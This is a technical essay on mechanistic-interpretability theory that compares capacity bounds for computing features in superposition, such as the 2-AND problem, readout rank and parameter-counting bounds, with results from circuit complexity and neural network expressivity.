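# Capacity bounds for computation in superposition, compared with circuit complexity and neural network expressivity theory

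## Features, sparse inputs and threshold circuits

Computation in superposition occurs when one layer of a neural network computes more properties of its input than the layer has neurons. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks by studying their internals. Researchers in that field repeatedly found neurons that respond to several unrelated properties. They proposed that networks compute many properties with shared neurons, which can work because only a few of the properties hold for any one input. Since 2024, a few papers have proved upper and lower bounds on the number of neurons or parameters needed to compute a given number of properties. Computer scientists had already spent decades proving similar theorems about circuits of logic gates and about which functions a neural network can express. Comparing the two bodies of work takes some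 care because they use different terms and, more importantly, count different things.

### Features as directions

Here, a feature is a Boolean property of the input that the network should track, such as whether a text is in French or whether it mentions a dog. A feature is active, with value 1, when the property holds, and has value 0 otherwise. A layer takes in m features and has n neurons, where n is called its width. Each neuron outputs one number, so the layer outputs a list of n numbers, called its activation vector.

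The tidy arrangement would give every feature a neuron of its own. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, work with something looser, as most of this literature does. Each feature i has a direction, a vector wᵢ in n-dimensional space, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the active features:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ, where each fᵢ is 0 or 1.

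We read feature i back by taking the inner product of h with wᵢ. If the directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, the result is exactly fᵢ.

An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) includes a short proof. If a weighted sum of perpendicular unit vectors is zero, its inner product with any one of those vectors is also zero. That inner product equals the vector's own weight, because all the other terms are zero, so every weight must be zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and there cannot be more of them than dimensions.

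Many more directions fit into a space if they may overlap slightly. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, calls two vectors ε-almost orthogonal when the cosine of the angle between them lies between −ε and ε; ε = 0.1 allows angles from 84 to 96 degrees. Kainen and Kůrková discovered in 1993 that exponentially many such directions fit into a high-dimensional space, as *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) describes. They later showed that n dimensions hold at least exp(nε²/2) of them, a bound quoted in *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021). Papers on superposition usually derive the same fact from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that M points fit into roughly (log M)/ε² dimensions with little change in the distances between them.

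GPT-3's activation vectors have 12,288 dimensions, and for ε = 0.1 the formula gives at least exp(61.4), or about 5 × 10²⁶, directions. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, for which the formula gives only 47 directions, fewer than the 768 available at exact right angles. Raising the tolerance to 0.2 increases that 47 to more than four million. The number of directions does grow exponentially with dimension, but the formula gives few at small dimensions, and Luisto warns that the standard estimates are poor below several thousand. The same caution applies to theorems about superposition that hold "for large n".

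Random vectors in high dimensions are usually almost orthogonal, so no careful construction is needed. *High-Dimensional Vector Semantics* (2018) uses vectors whose entries are +1/√n or −1/√n with equal probability. The overlap of two such vectors is an average of n random signs. It has mean zero and a typical size of 1/√n, and the chance of a much larger overlap shrinks exponentially with n. Gorban, Tyukin and colleagues (2015), in *Approximation with Random Bases*, state more generally that an exponentially large set of random vectors is pairwise almost orthogonal with probability close to one.

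### Interference, and why sparsity helps

When feature directions are not quite perpendicular, the inner product of h with wᵢ equals fᵢ plus an interference term, to which every other active feature contributes the overlap between its direction and wᵢ. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives a worst-case bound: if no two directions overlap by more than ε and at most k features are active, interference is at most kε. For example, if a feature is judged active when its inner product exceeds 1/2, then with ε = 0.1 the judgment is correct for up to four active features, regardless of which ones they are.

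The worst case is pessimistic because overlaps of random directions have random signs and partly cancel. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, estimate typical interference to be on the order of √(k/n). For n = 768 and k = 8 active features, that is about 0.1, which is small compared with a signal of 1. With 5,000 features active at once, it would be about 2.5, too large for the reading to be useful. For a given n, the estimate depends on the number of features active at once and not on m, the number in the dictionary, although m enters through a logarithm when every reading has to be right at once.

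An input is k-sparse when at most k of its m features are active. Nearly all the theorems assume k-sparse inputs with k small: they specify a set of admissible inputs and require the network to be correct only on those. Shi and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong without this restriction, using three feature directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If one feature is active, its reading is 1 and the other two are −1/2, so setting negative readings to zero recovers all three values exactly. If all three are active, their directions sum to zero, so the activation vector is the same as when no features are active, and no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

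Everything so far describes representation in superposition, where a layer stores m features in fewer than m dimensions and the features can be read back. In computation in superposition, the layer uses fewer than m' neurons to compute m' new features that are functions of the old ones. The two are easy to confuse because both involve almost-orthogonal directions, but the exponential count above applies only to storage.

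The theorems also assume that the features are known. In a trained network they usually aren't, and Shi and colleagues mention evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves rather than as 0 or 1 along a single direction. Boolean features are an idealisation, but circuit theory would have little application here without them.

### Gates, circuits and their cost

Circuit complexity is the branch of computer science that measures how many simple components it takes to compute a function. The simplest component is a Boolean gate of fan-in two, which takes two bits and outputs one, such as their AND or OR. A threshold gate, the oldest mathematical model of a neuron, takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if their weighted sum exceeds a fixed bias and 0 otherwise.

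Baldi and Venkatesh (1988), in *On Properties of Networks of Neuron-Like Elements*, reviewed Boolean and threshold circuits for readers who knew neural networks but not circuits. A Boolean gate computes one function, but changing the weights of a threshold gate with m inputs lets it compute somewhere between 2^(m²/2) and 2^(m²) different functions. Parity, the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of input bits are 1, shows the advantage of this flexibility. Yao proved that a circuit of any fixed depth needs more than polynomially many Boolean gates to compute parity, even with unlimited fan-in. A two-layer threshold circuit can compute the parity of m bits with m + 1 gates. The j-th gate in the first layer outputs 1 when at least j inputs are active, and the last gate adds these outputs with alternating weights +1 and −1, starting with +1. The sum is 1 when the number of active inputs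 is odd and 0 when it is even.

The size of a circuit is its number of gates, its wires are the connections between them, and its depth is the number of layers from input to output. Weight precision, the number of bits needed to write down each weight, also matters, but analyses that treat weights as real numbers leave it out. *Limits on representing Boolean functions by linear combinations of simple functions* (2018) states that there are 2^Θ(m²) threshold functions of m variables, where the exponent grows in proportion to m². Specifying one of them takes about m² bits, and a threshold gate has only m weights and a bias to hold those bits, so some threshold gates need on the order of m bits per weight. Two theorems that count the same number of neurons may therefore concern quite different machines if one allows only a few bits per weight and the other allows arbitrary weights.

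Modern networks mostly use rectified linear units (ReLUs) instead of threshold gates. A ReLU computes the same weighted sum plus a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(t) = max(0, t). *Primitive Recursion without Composition* (2026) uses the identity that, for integer t, ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) equals 0 when t ≤ 0 and 1 when t ≥ 1, so two ReLUs can exactly replace one threshold gate on integers. Conversion in the other direction is less efficient. *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates* (2017) reports Maass's result that very general families of neural networks can be converted into threshold circuits whose depth grows by at most a constant factor and whose size grows polynomially.

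A polynomial increase in size matters here, unlike for most purposes in complexity theory, because the superposition results are about exponents. The whole dispute may be whether n neurons compute about n features or about n², and a translation that squares the size erases that distinction. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) notes more generally that it is not obvious how to apply circuit theorems to neural networks, even though threshold circuits are a special case of them, because networks have real-valued inputs and outputs and a continuous activation function. Boolean features remove part of that obstacle, but the intermediate activation vectors are still real-valued.

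### The 2-AND problem

The AND of two features is about the simplest new feature to compute, and a single ReLU can do it. For x and y equal to 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Computing m' ANDs this way takes m' neurons, so computing the AND of every pair of m features takes m(m − 1)/2. This direct solution works on every input, sparse or not, and is the benchmark for methods that use fewer neurons.

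*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) formalizes the challenge as 2-AND, a problem from earlier work by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni. For fixed m and m', an instance is an ordered list of m' different pairs drawn from m input features. The network must output the AND of each pair, in list order, on every admissible input. With only m = 4 features and m' = 3 outputs, there are already 120 instances. A single architecture must handle every instance by changing its parameters, and the counting bounds on how many features a network can compute rest on this requirement. The universal AND problem, in which the list contains all pairs, has only one instance up to order.

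The inputs have to allow at least two active features, because every AND is 0 when only one is active. With k active features, at most k(k − 1)/2 of the ANDs are 1, so sparse inputs give sparse outputs.

Three features and two neurons are enough to see an actual saving. Let the neurons be

a = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 2) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − 2).

With at most one feature active, both neurons output 0. If features 1 and 2 are active, (a, b) is (1, 0); for features 1 and 3 it is (0, 1), and for 2 and 3 it is (1, 1). So the AND of 1 and 2 is true exactly when a − b exceeds 1/2, the AND of 1 and 3 when b − a exceeds 1/2, and the AND of 2 and 3 when a + b exceeds 3/2. Two neurons are therefore enough to compute three ANDs correctly on all seven inputs with at most two features active. On the eighth input, with all three active, both neurons output 2 and the first two tests wrongly come out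 false, so the saving depends on excluding that input.

The example also shows why comparisons with circuits are awkward. A circuit theorist would count the three final tests as gates, for a total of five, and prefer the direct solution with three. In general, if outputs count as gates, a circuit with m' different outputs has at least m' gates, so superposition could never save gates. The superposition papers count only the shared layer. Li and colleagues explicitly count the width of the stored vector, and give each gate its own readout unit. Adler and Shavit are stricter and require both the inputs and the outputs of a layer to be compressed into n numbers, so that another layer can continue from there. The running network then has no layer of width m'. Adler and Shavit's accounting seems to me fairer if the aim is to model one layer in the middle of a deep network.

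Researchers in circuit complexity and expressivity theory mostly study which functions a network can compute, and how many units it needs at a given depth. They usually require the network to be correct on every input, and it often has one output, as in the circuits that Baldi and Venkatesh describe. In 2-AND, each output is trivial to compute alone, but computing many at once with shared neurons is difficult. The network has to be correct only on sparse inputs.

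Baldi and Venkatesh remark in passing that one often needs a function on only a polynomial number of the 2^m possible inputs, a vanishingly small fraction, and that shallow circuits of polynomial size then suffice. Sparse inputs fit this description. With m = 1,000 features and at most two active, only 500,501 of roughly 10³⁰¹ inputs are admissible. The observation that small circuits can handle sparse inputs is therefore nearly forty years old. However, Baldi and Venkatesh's remark gives no exponent and does not address how many outputs can share the same neurons. This leaves the question of which superposition results follow from older theorems when inputs are restricted to sparse ones.

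## Reading features out: linear readout, threshold readout and matrix rank

The statement that n neurons hold m features can mean several things, and the number of neurons needed depends heavily on which is meant. For a linear readout, a weighted sum of the neurons must lie within ε of the feature's value. For a threshold readout, the weighted sum only has to fall on the correct side of a bias. If exactly one of a million features is active at a time, the standard construction for linear readout uses hundreds of neurons, while threshold readout needs two.

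### Two kinds of matrix rank

The features form a matrix F with one row for each admissible input and one column for each feature. An entry is 1 if the feature is active on that input and 0 otherwise. The layer's activation vectors h(x) form a second matrix H, which also has one row for each input but only n columns. A linear readout of feature i is a vector rᵢ, and its reading on input x is the inner product of rᵢ with h(x). If the m readout vectors are the columns of a matrix R, the product HR contains the reading of every feature on every input.

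The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent rows, and HR has rank at most n because H has only n columns. If every reading is within ε of the true value, HR matches F to within ε in each entry. Conversely, any matrix of rank n that is this close to F factors into an H and an R, which give the activation vectors and readouts. The smallest sufficient n is therefore the smallest rank of any matrix within ε of F in each entry, known as the approximate rank of F. Adding a bias to each readout changes this minimum by at most one.

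For threshold readout, subtracting each feature's bias from its column of HR gives a matrix of rank at most n + 1. This matrix must be positive where F has a 1 and negative where F has a 0. The sign rank of a pattern of signs is the smallest rank of any matrix with that pattern, so n must be at least the sign rank of F's pattern minus one. Neither argument depends on how the network computes h(x), so a lower bound on either rank applies to every network. A small rank shows only that suitable activation vectors exist.

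Both notions come from communication complexity, which studies how many bits two parties must exchange to compute a function when each knows only part of its input. Here one party knows x, the other knows i, and they want the value of feature i on x. If they may err with a small fixed probability, the logarithm of the approximate rank is a lower bound on the number of bits they must exchange. If they only need to be right slightly more than half the time, the logarithm of the sign rank gives that number almost exactly.

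Forster proved in 2002 that an N × N matrix of signs has sign rank at least N divided by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector. This was the first strong lower bound on the sign rank of an explicit matrix, and it implies lower bounds for threshold circuits of depth two. To apply it to readout, suppose the inputs are all 2²⁰ strings of 20 bits and the features are the parities of all 2²⁰ subsets of those bits. Their sign matrix has spectral norm 2¹⁰, so even threshold readout needs at least 1,023 neurons, regardless of the encoding and the precision. These features are far from sparse, though, because every input except the all-zero string activates half of them.

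### One active feature at a time

If exactly one feature is active on each input, F is the m × m identity matrix. For linear readout, we can assign the features almost-orthogonal directions and read each feature along its own. The usual random construction, worked through in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026), needs about (4 ln m)/ε² neurons, or roughly 880 for a million features and ε = 1/4.

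A short argument shows that no cleverer encoding removes the interference. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, start from the fact that the trace of a matrix of rank at most n is at most √n times the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Scale the readouts so that each feature reads as 1 when it alone is active. The trace is then m, and rearranging the inequality gives an average squared interference of at least

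(m − n) / (n(m − 1)),

which is close to 1/n when m is much larger than n. Some pair of features must therefore interfere by about 1/√n. The three directions at 120 degrees in a plane meet this bound exactly: with m = 3 and n = 2 it gives 1/4, and their overlaps are −1/2.

This only shows that n must be at least about 1/ε², with no dependence on m. Alon (2003) proved the stronger result that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries below ε has rank at least proportional to log m / (ε² log(1/ε)), for ε between 1/√m and 1/2. Garg and colleagues use this theorem to prove their own lower bound. Alon's theorem and the random construction together show that linear readout at a fixed ε requires on the order of log m neurons.

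Borobia and colleagues also measured how close trained networks come to the 1/n floor. Random codes were within 0.05% of it. All 40 released matrices they examined were further away, by between 0.6% and 20%. Most of these matrices came from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to decompose another model's activations into feature directions. Being close to the floor is therefore not evidence that training has found an efficient arrangement, because random directions are even closer.

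Threshold readout of the same identity matrix takes only two neurons. Let the activation vector be (i, i²) when feature i is active, and let the readout for feature i test whether

2i·x₁ − x₂ > i² − 1/2.

If the active feature is j, the left side minus the right side is 2ij − j² − i² + 1/2, which equals 1/2 − (i − j)². This is 1/2 when j = i and at most −1/2 otherwise, so every test gives the right answer for any m. The activation vectors lie on a parabola, and each test corresponds to a line that separates one of them from all the others. A single neuron would not be enough for three or more features, because a single threshold on a line cannot separate a middle point from the points on both sides of it.

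These tests need high numerical precision when there are many features. A network's activations have a limited range, so we divide the first coordinate by m and the second by m² to bring both between 0 and 1. The tests still work with adjusted weights, but the distance from each point to its line, the margin, is now between about 0.2/m² and 0.5/m². That is a few times 10⁻⁷ for a thousand features and a few times 10⁻¹³ for a million. Single-precision arithmetic rounds numbers just below 1 by up to 3 × 10⁻⁸, so with a million features rounding error alone would make the tests fail.

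Suppose the margin must stay at a fixed γ, because noise could shift a reading by that much, and no activation vector is longer than 1. With readout vectors of length 1, the reading of feature i when feature i is active must differ by at least 2γ from its reading when feature j is active, so the two activation vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all m vectors therefore do not overlap, and they fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives m ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ⁿ, so n is again at least proportional to log m. The two-neuron code uses precision in place of the missing neurons. For a million features, i takes 20 bits and i² takes 40. Whether two neurons or hundreds is more realistic depends on how much noise the readout has to tolerate, which neither rank alone determines.

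### Three definitions of a linear feature

Hänni and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a layer can represent a feature linearly. A feature is linearly separable (threshold readout) if some vector gives a higher reading on every input where the feature is active than on any input where it is inactive. Features are ε-linearly represented (linear readout) if each has a readout vector whose reading is within ε of the feature's value on every admissible input. Features are ReLU-linearly represented if, after a ReLU sets negative readings to zero, the expected length of the error vector is below ε. Because this last definition averages over inputs and allows large errors on rare ones, it corresponds to neither rank.

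The averaging can make a large difference. If one neuron stores two features as f₁ − f₂, the ReLU of this value recovers f₁ and the ReLU of its negative recovers f₂, except when both are active. Shi and colleagues note that, as the features become sparser, the fraction of variance that a ReLU decoder leaves unexplained goes to zero, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

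Hänni and colleagues work with the ε-linear definition because later layers have to compute with the features, and separability is not enough for that. Here is a small example with two neurons:

| Active features | Activation vector |
|---|---|
| both | (0.1, 0.1) |
| only feature 1 | (1, −0.1) |
| only feature 2 | (−0.1, 1) |
| neither | (−0.1, −0.1) |

The sign of the first neuron gives feature 1 and the sign of the second gives feature 2, so both features are separable, along perpendicular directions. But the vector for both features being active lies inside the triangle formed by the other three vectors. Any threshold that accepts it must also accept at least one of those three, so no threshold readout computes the AND.

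Another layer can fix this case by computing (ReLU(t + 0.1) − ReLU(t − 0.1))/0.2, which turns each neuron's value t into an exact 0 or 1 and makes the AND easy to compute. But the scaling factor, here 1/0.2, grows without limit as the margin shrinks, and it also multiplies any noise. Hänni and colleagues state that when separable features have arbitrarily small margins, there may be no ReLU layer whose outputs make the AND separable.

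Features that are ε-linearly represented avoid this problem. If two readings are each within ε of the true values, their sum minus 1 is off by less than 2ε. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so its output is within 2ε of the AND. The error bound still doubles with each such step, so a deep construction has to remove the error between steps.

### When several features are active

The parabola code fails once two features are active, because their vectors add. If features 1 and 3 are active, the sum is (4, 10). The test for feature 2 computes 4·4 − 10 = 6, which exceeds 3.5, so it wrongly reports feature 2 as active. The sum still determines which two features are active, since i + j and i² + j² together determine the pair, but a threshold cannot recover them.

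Few neurons are still enough if the encoding does not have to be a sum of directions. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) encode exactly k active features by the polynomial p(y) = ∏(y − l)², where l runs over the indices of the active features. The leading coefficient is always 1, so the layer stores only the other 2k. The value p(i) is 0 if feature i is active and at least 1 if it is not. Since p(i) is a weighted sum of the stored coefficients plus a constant, a single threshold can determine whether feature i is active. The sign rank is therefore at most 2k + 1, whatever the number of features. For k = 1, this is the parabola code, apart from the order and scaling of the coordinates. With 20 active features out of a million, 40 neurons suffice in principle, but the constant term of the polynomial can reach 10²⁴⁰.

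Garg and colleagues study how many neurons are needed when the activation vector h must be a sum of feature directions. They distinguish this condition, linear storage, from linear access, which means that a weighted sum of neurons recovers each feature. Given linear storage, they prove that on the order of k² log m neurons are enough to read every feature to within a fixed ε on every k-sparse input, and that at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary.

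An arbitrary decoder needs far fewer dimensions than a linear one. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few linear measurements, gives order k log(m/k) dimensions for the same stored sums. Its standard decoder, ℓ₁ minimization, finds the feature vector with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed h. So when k is more than a few features, a layer can store features linearly without making them linearly accessible.

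Garg and colleagues show that, for Boolean features and k below √m, threshold readout of linearly stored features obeys the same lower bound, including the factor of k², despite what the two-neuron code might suggest. Scale each readout vector so that its own feature contributes 1. The bias must then be below 1, or the feature would go undetected when it is active alone. If k other features each contributed more than 1/k, activating them together would push the reading above 1 and cause a false alarm, so most contributions must be smaller than about 1/k. The matrix of contributions is therefore close to the identity with ε ≈ 1/k, and Alon's bound for that ε is of order k² log m / log k. Under linear storage, threshold readout of many features is thus no easier than linear readout with a tolerance of 1/k.

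Justifying the word "most" requires a further argument, because Alon's theorem guarantees only one large entry. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every subset of about m/(4k + 1) features and conclude that each subset must contain an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, which limits how many edges a graph can have if it contains no large group of mutually connected points, then implies that there are many interfering pairs, so some readout vector must overlap substantially with at least 2k features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, and activating k of those features together produces the error. The result also covers readouts with a bias followed by a ReLU or any other increasing function, since such a function preserves the order of the readings.

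Garg and colleagues show that each readout vector has to be almost orthogonal to the directions of the other features. The feature directions themselves do not have to be almost orthogonal to each other, although this is commonly assumed. By adding one long common vector to every feature direction and a different long common vector to every readout vector, they construct codes in which all feature directions are nearly parallel to each other, and so are all readout vectors. When all vectors have length close to 1, the feature directions do have to be almost orthogonal.

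### Every sparse input, or nearly every one

The factor of k² comes from requiring a fixed dictionary of directions to work on every k-sparse input, including the ones on which the interference happens to add up. For k features chosen independently of the directions, the overlaps partly cancel. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that with random directions and no added noise,

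n ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ)

neurons suffice for reading all m features within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With k = 20, m = 10⁶, ε = 1/2 and δ = 1%, this gives about 3,100 neurons. The random construction of Garg and colleagues, with the same 1% chance of failure, needs about 103,000 to guarantee correct readings on every 20-sparse input. Both figures are sufficient and not necessary, but much of the gap reflects a real difference between the two requirements. A dictionary of 3,100 dimensions has inputs on which it fails, and someone who knew the directions could look for them.

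Other recent papers find the same split. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study whether a readout with a bias and a ReLU gives positive values for exactly the active features. For suitable dictionaries and random inputs, this works with up to about n/log m active features. If the readout must work for every input, the number falls to about √(n/log m) with Gaussian random directions and about √n with equiangular tight frames, the most evenly spread sets of unit vectors. The three directions at 120 degrees form one such frame. These frames contain at most n(n + 1)/2 vectors, so they cannot supply exponentially many features.

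Trained networks seem to follow the scaling for typical inputs. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained a small model to compress sparse features into n neurons and reconstruct them with a ReLU. In narrow models, some features received almost no direction, even though all were equally frequent. The width at which every feature received a direction grew like k log(m/k), where k is the average number of active features. This is the compressed-sensing rate, although the model's decoder is only a single layer. Training minimized the average squared error rather than the error on the worst inputs.

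### Reading every pairwise AND

A threshold readout can also compute new features, such as the AND of two stored ones. Li and colleagues store m features along Gaussian random directions and activate k of them at random. To read the AND of features i and j, they take the dot product of h with the sum of the two features' directions and apply a threshold. Without interference, the dot product would be the number of active features in the pair (0, 1 or 2), so the threshold is set between 1 and 2. They calculate how large n must be to read all m(m − 1)/2 ANDs as k and m/k grow.

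The answer depends on what counts as success. One criterion is that the expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero, and the other is that the probability of having no wrong output goes to one. It also depends on whether the bias stays at 3/2 or takes its best value. With λ₁ = √(2 ln k) and λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − k)), the four thresholds are:

| Criterion | Bias | Dimensions needed | Limit, in units of k log m | k = 20, m = 10⁶ |
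|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors vanish | 3/2 | 8k(λ₁² + λ₀²) | 16 | about 5,400 |
| No errors, with high probability | 3/2 | 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)² | 8 | about 4,700 |
| Expected errors vanish | best | 2k(√2·λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² | 4 | about 3,400 |
| No errors, with high probability | best | k(3λ₁ + λ₀)² | 2 | about 3,200 |

A rough calculation recovers the formulas. If a pair has one active member, its reading is 1 plus noise with variance about 2k/n, and the reading exceeds 3/2 with probability roughly exp(−n/(16k)). There are k(m − k) such pairs, so the expected number of errors vanishes when n exceeds 16k·ln(k(m − k)), which is the first formula.

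The probability of having no errors depends on the most extreme readings. The reading of a pair is the sum of two single-feature readings, each with noise of size √(k/n). The largest of k such noise terms is about λ₁√(k/n), and the largest of m − k is about λ₀√(k/n). The pair most likely to cause an error combines the highest active reading with the highest inactive one. Its reading stays below 3/2 if (λ₁ + λ₀)√(k/n) < 1/2, which gives the second formula. The best bias must lie above this reading and below the sum of the two lowest active readings, which is about 2 − 2λ₁√(k/n). This is possible when (3λ₁ + λ₀)√(k/n) < 1, which is the last formula.

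The expected number of errors and the probability of having no errors are different criteria because the ANDs share their readings. One very high reading makes many ANDs fail together, so a few rare draws can dominate the average number of errors. Li and colleagues call the two cases the ball and the box, after the shapes that the extreme noise values fill. These values would fill a disc if each pair had independent noise, but they fill a rectangle when the pairs share readings. In an extreme test with k = 1,024 and m = k⁶⁴, all 4,096 simulated draws were free of errors, although the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. In practice, the probability of having no errors seems the more informative criterion, at least when a rare input that causes a catastrophic number of errors is no worse than a rare input that causes a few.

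The constants 16, 8, 4 and 2 hold only when log k is negligible compared with log m. For k = 20 and m = 10⁶, they give about 4,400, 2,200, 1,100 and 550 dimensions, and the last figure is too small by a factor of almost six. If log k and log m are nearly equal, all four thresholds approach 32k log k. Even the full formulas are first-order estimates. In simulations with k between 64 and 1,024, a network close to the last threshold was free of errors in only about 15% of draws. The bias has a large effect near that threshold. With k = 1,024, m = k⁴ and 35% more dimensions than the threshold, a near-optimal bias succeeded on 3,984 of 4,096 draws, while a bias of 3/2 succeeded on only two.

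Reading the individual features first and computing exact ANDs in a second step could take fewer dimensions than computing the ANDs directly. The corresponding threshold for reading the features is k(λ₁ + λ₀)², or about 1,200 dimensions in the example. Sparse-recovery algorithms need still fewer. The Lasso, a regression method that penalizes the sum of absolute coefficients, finds the active features from about 2k ln(m − k) measurements, or about 550 in the example. If the values are nonnegative and free of noise, ℓ₁ minimization typically succeeds with about 2k ln(m/k), or about 430. When log k is negligible, both match the constant 2 of the best AND threshold, so these algorithms need fewer dimensions in the example because k is not that small. They usually run for many iterations, while the AND readout is one layer. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement such iterative decoders,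 which would let a deep network use features that no single linear readout can recover.

All these widths exclude the readout units, and the pairs of a million features need about 5 × 10¹¹ of them. Counting these units as gates would remove the saving, as it did in the three-feature example. Counting wires makes the comparison worse, because each unit has 3,200 inputs instead of two. Even recovering the features first would add a layer of a million threshold units. Hänni and colleagues' universal-AND layer has width only polylogarithmic in m, but that width also excludes the readouts.

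The result changes again under Adler and Shavit's accounting, which requires the network to pack the ANDs into another compressed layer. With 20 active features, 190 of the ANDs are true. By Li and colleagues' threshold, storing these outputs along random directions takes roughly 21,000 dimensions if the expected number of reading errors is to vanish. That is about six times the 3,400 needed to compute the ANDs under the same criterion, so storing the results takes most of the width in this example.

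## Counting functions: how parameters limit the number of features

The limits on readout apply to activations, however the network computed them, but the weights impose a separate limit. A network that computes a million ANDs must store which pairs of features it combines, and a small weight matrix cannot hold that much information. Adler and Shavit used this observation to prove what they call the first lower bounds for a network computing in superposition. Their proof works by counting functions. Shannon used the same method in 1949 to show that almost all Boolean functions of N variables need on the order of 2^N/N gates of fan-in two, as Kılıç recounts in *On the Complexity of Neural Network Representations* (2024).

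### One parameter string per function

Adler and Shavit consider a fixed program T that takes a parameter string and an input u. For a neural network, T is the architecture and the string lists the weights. They suppose that T can compute every function in some family F, meaning that each function g in F has a string P(g) such that T(P(g), u) = g(u) for all admissible inputs u. They put no other condition on T, so it can be a neural network of any depth with any activation function, or another kind of program.

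If two functions had the same string, T would produce the same outputs for both, so they would be the same function. Different functions therefore need different strings. There are 2^b strings of b bits, which gives the counting bound

b ≥ log₂|F|.

When strings can vary in length, some functions may have shorter ones, but fewer than one function in 2^c can have a string more than c bits shorter than log₂|F|. Adler and Shavit state their theorem for "almost all" functions without this allowance of c bits, which is slightly too strong, but a few bits are negligible in a bound of millions.

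For 2-AND, it is enough to count the orders in which the network may have to output the ANDs of one fixed set of m' pairs. There are m'! such orders. When only the two features in a pair are active, that pair's AND is the only one that is true, and its position in the output is the pair's position in the order. Any two orders put some pair in different positions, so they give different outputs on that pair's input. The family therefore contains m'! different functions, even on inputs with only two active features. Since log₂(m'!) is about m'·log₂(m'/e), the parameters need on the order of m' log m' bits.

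The step from bits to neurons requires an assumption about the shape of the network. In Adler and Shavit's model, each layer multiplies a vector of n numbers by an n × n matrix. With L layers and b bits per weight, the matrices hold Lbn² bits, so

n ≥ √(log₂(m'!) / (bL)).

For constant b and L, n is at least of order √(m' log m'), so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features in the worst case.

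For m' = 10⁶, log₂(m'!) is about 18.5 million bits. Storing them takes 2.3 million 8-bit weights, or one square matrix with n of about 1,520. For a matrix of GPT-3's width, the same calculation gives a limit of about 50 million ANDs, which is far below the 5 × 10²⁶ almost-orthogonal directions available.

The bound on bits holds whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition, but the bound on neurons holds only when they are. If each of the million outputs has its own readout unit with n eight-bit weights, the readout layer holds 8n million bits, which exceeds the 18.5 million-bit bound once n reaches 3. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni used this kind of arrangement, with uncompressed inputs and outputs. Their construction needs fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's lower bound but does not contradict it, because the long rectangular matrices can store the list of pairs.

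### How much depends on the order

Whether it is reasonable to count orders is debatable, so it helps to see what happens without them. An unordered list is a choice of m' pairs out of the m(m − 1)/2 possible ones. The following figures are for a million ANDs and one square matrix of 8-bit weights:

| Family | Bits | n |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed list, in every order | 18.5 million | 1,520 |
| Every ordered list, m = 2,000 | 20.5 million | 1,600 |
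| Every unordered list, m = 2,000 | 2.0 million | 500 |
| Every unordered list, m = 10⁶ | 20.4 million | 1,600 |

With 2,000 input features there are 1,999,000 pairs, and the million ANDs are about half of them. The list can be described with one yes-or-no bit per pair, or about two million bits. With a million input features there are 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and specifying which million to compute takes more bits than ordering a fixed list of a million. The order therefore matters mainly when the list includes a large share of all pairs. In the extreme case of universal AND, which includes every pair, the unordered counting bound is zero.

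For a layer in the middle of a deep network, the unordered count seems more appropriate, because renumbering the features between two layers and changing the second layer's weights to match does not change the function the network computes. The order matters only if something outside the layer fixes which direction represents each output. Adler and Shavit acknowledge in their limitations section that their sharpest bounds rely on ordered outputs and may overstate the constraint for other tasks.

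The definition of the unordered problem is also weaker than it first appears. It requires the network to output the right collection of values in any order. When exactly two features are active, at most one AND is true, so this collection contains either a single 1 or none. A network with one output could give the same information by indicating whether the active pair is on the list. The two million bits are therefore needed to store a graph with 2,000 nodes and a million edges, even if the network computes only one new feature.

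Listing the pairs one by one takes log₂(1,999,000), or 20.9, bits per AND. The total is 20.9 million bits, only 2% above the ordered count's minimum of 20.5 million. The direct solution, with one neuron for each AND, needs only this list, so superposition barely shortens the description. Superposition uses fewer neurons because a dense matrix can spread the same information over all its entries, while the direct solution leaves nearly all possible connections unused.

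### Networks that make mistakes

Trained networks make errors, so Adler and Shavit extend the theorem to networks that are wrong on a fraction ε < 1/2 of inputs. Errors from randomness inside the network do not invalidate the argument, because if each answer is right more than half the time, repeating the computation and taking the majority recovers the function.

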